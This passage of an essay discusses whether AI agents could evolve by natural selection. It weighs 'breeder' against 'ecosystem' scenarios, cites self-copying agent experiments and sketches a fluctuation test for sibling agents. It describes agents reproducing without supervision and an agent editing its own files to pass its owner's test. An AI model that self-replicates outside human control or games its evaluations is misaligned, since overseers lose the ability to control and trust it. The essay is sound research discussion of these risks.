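Even if most changes in agents are directed, that doesn't rule out evolution by natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin's widely used conditions require only that individuals vary, that some variants reproduce more than others, and that offspring inherit the difference. As Boudry and Friederich point out, these conditions don't specify where the variation comes from.

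Boudry and Friederich think that intelligent direction matters. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a *Darwinian space*, which places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately they replicate and how smoothly fitness changes from one variant to the next. A process moves further from the typical Darwinian case the more that intelligent agents direct it. Large redesigns and features borrowed across lineages move it further still. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. They complain that his argument leaves it unclear whether AI mutations would come from copying errors or from design.

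They also distinguish directing variation from guiding selection, and consider selection more important. Dog breeders couldn't direct the mutations they relied on, but still got docile dogs by choosing which ones bred. By this reasoning, a lineage of agents stays domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and "goes feral" if it starts to reproduce without supervision. Even then, its evolution might not be blind, since capable agents could plan it themselves.

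Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They see directed variation as a reason for more concern. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, stresses that such AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. The Brighter Side of News reports in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* that the researchers also compare borrowing code to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from other lineages.

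These positions are compatible on mutation, because directed variation can make evolution both faster and less typically Darwinian. The dispute is mainly about selection. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, rejects the suggestion that the Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to an ecosystem, because its designers chose the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce. He answers the objection that many users now copy and modify open models by arguing that these users are still breeders, even if their tastes differ.

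Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which agents copied themselves, including Palisade's, as evidence that an ecosystem could form, although Palisade's researchers had given their agents that task. They also argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. The comparison is weak in one respect that bears on mutation, because an agent can edit its own files to suit its owner's test, while a dog can't alter its genes to suit a breeder's.

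Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable thresholds for distinguishing breeder settings from ecosystem settings. One useful measurement would be whether agents make a heritable change in response to a new condition or already carry it when the condition arises.

### A fluctuation test for sibling agents

Luria and Delbrück answered the same question for bacteria with their *fluctuation test*, which compares how much the number of resistant cells varies between separate cultures. Researchers could run a version of it on agents, here to find out when they acquire a note telling them to write short reports:

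1. Start 100 families, each from an identical copy of the example agent. Let no family share files or messages with another.
2. Give every agent ordinary work, then have each one copy itself. Repeat this until there have been seven rounds of copying and each family has 128 agents.
3. Move all the agents to servers with very little disk space and let each finish one job.
4. Start a new copy from each agent's saved files on a server with plenty of space, and count the copies that still write short reports.

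Suppose an average of about four agents per family carry the note. If agents write it in response to the small disks, each agent has the same independent chance of 1 in 32 of carrying it. If they acquire it during ordinary work, each new copy has a chance of about 1 in 112 of acquiring it, and all its descendants inherit it. A copy that acquires the note in the first round accounts for 64 carriers, including itself, while one that acquires it in the last round accounts for only one.

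| | Written in response to the small disks | Acquired during ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Average carriers per family | 4 | 4 |
| Variance between families | 4 | 68 |
| Families with no carriers, out of 100 | 2 | 32 |
| Families with 16 or more carriers, out of 100 | 0 | 6 |

The averages are the same under both explanations, so only the spread distinguishes them. A third pattern is possible in agents, because a flawed shared instruction or an update to a rented model could lead most agents in every family to acquire the note at about the same time. The similarly high counts across families would then look like a response to the disks, unless the researchers also tested some families that never moved.

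Researchers can check agents more directly than they could check bacteria. Nobody could inspect a cell for resistance without exposing it to the virus, but researchers can save every agent's files just before the move and search them for the note. If the change is in the weights, they can restart the saved agents on an ordinary server and test how they behave. That might make the full 12,800-agent experiment unnecessary.

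Neither method fully settles whether a change was directed, because agents, unlike bacteria, can prepare for something they have never met. An agent that reads an announcement about smaller disks may write its note weeks before the move, and its family would then show the jackpot that Luria and Delbrück took as a sign of chance. To check for this, the researchers could send the announcement to only half of the families. If the note arose more often in those families before the move, the agents were writing it because they expected to need it.
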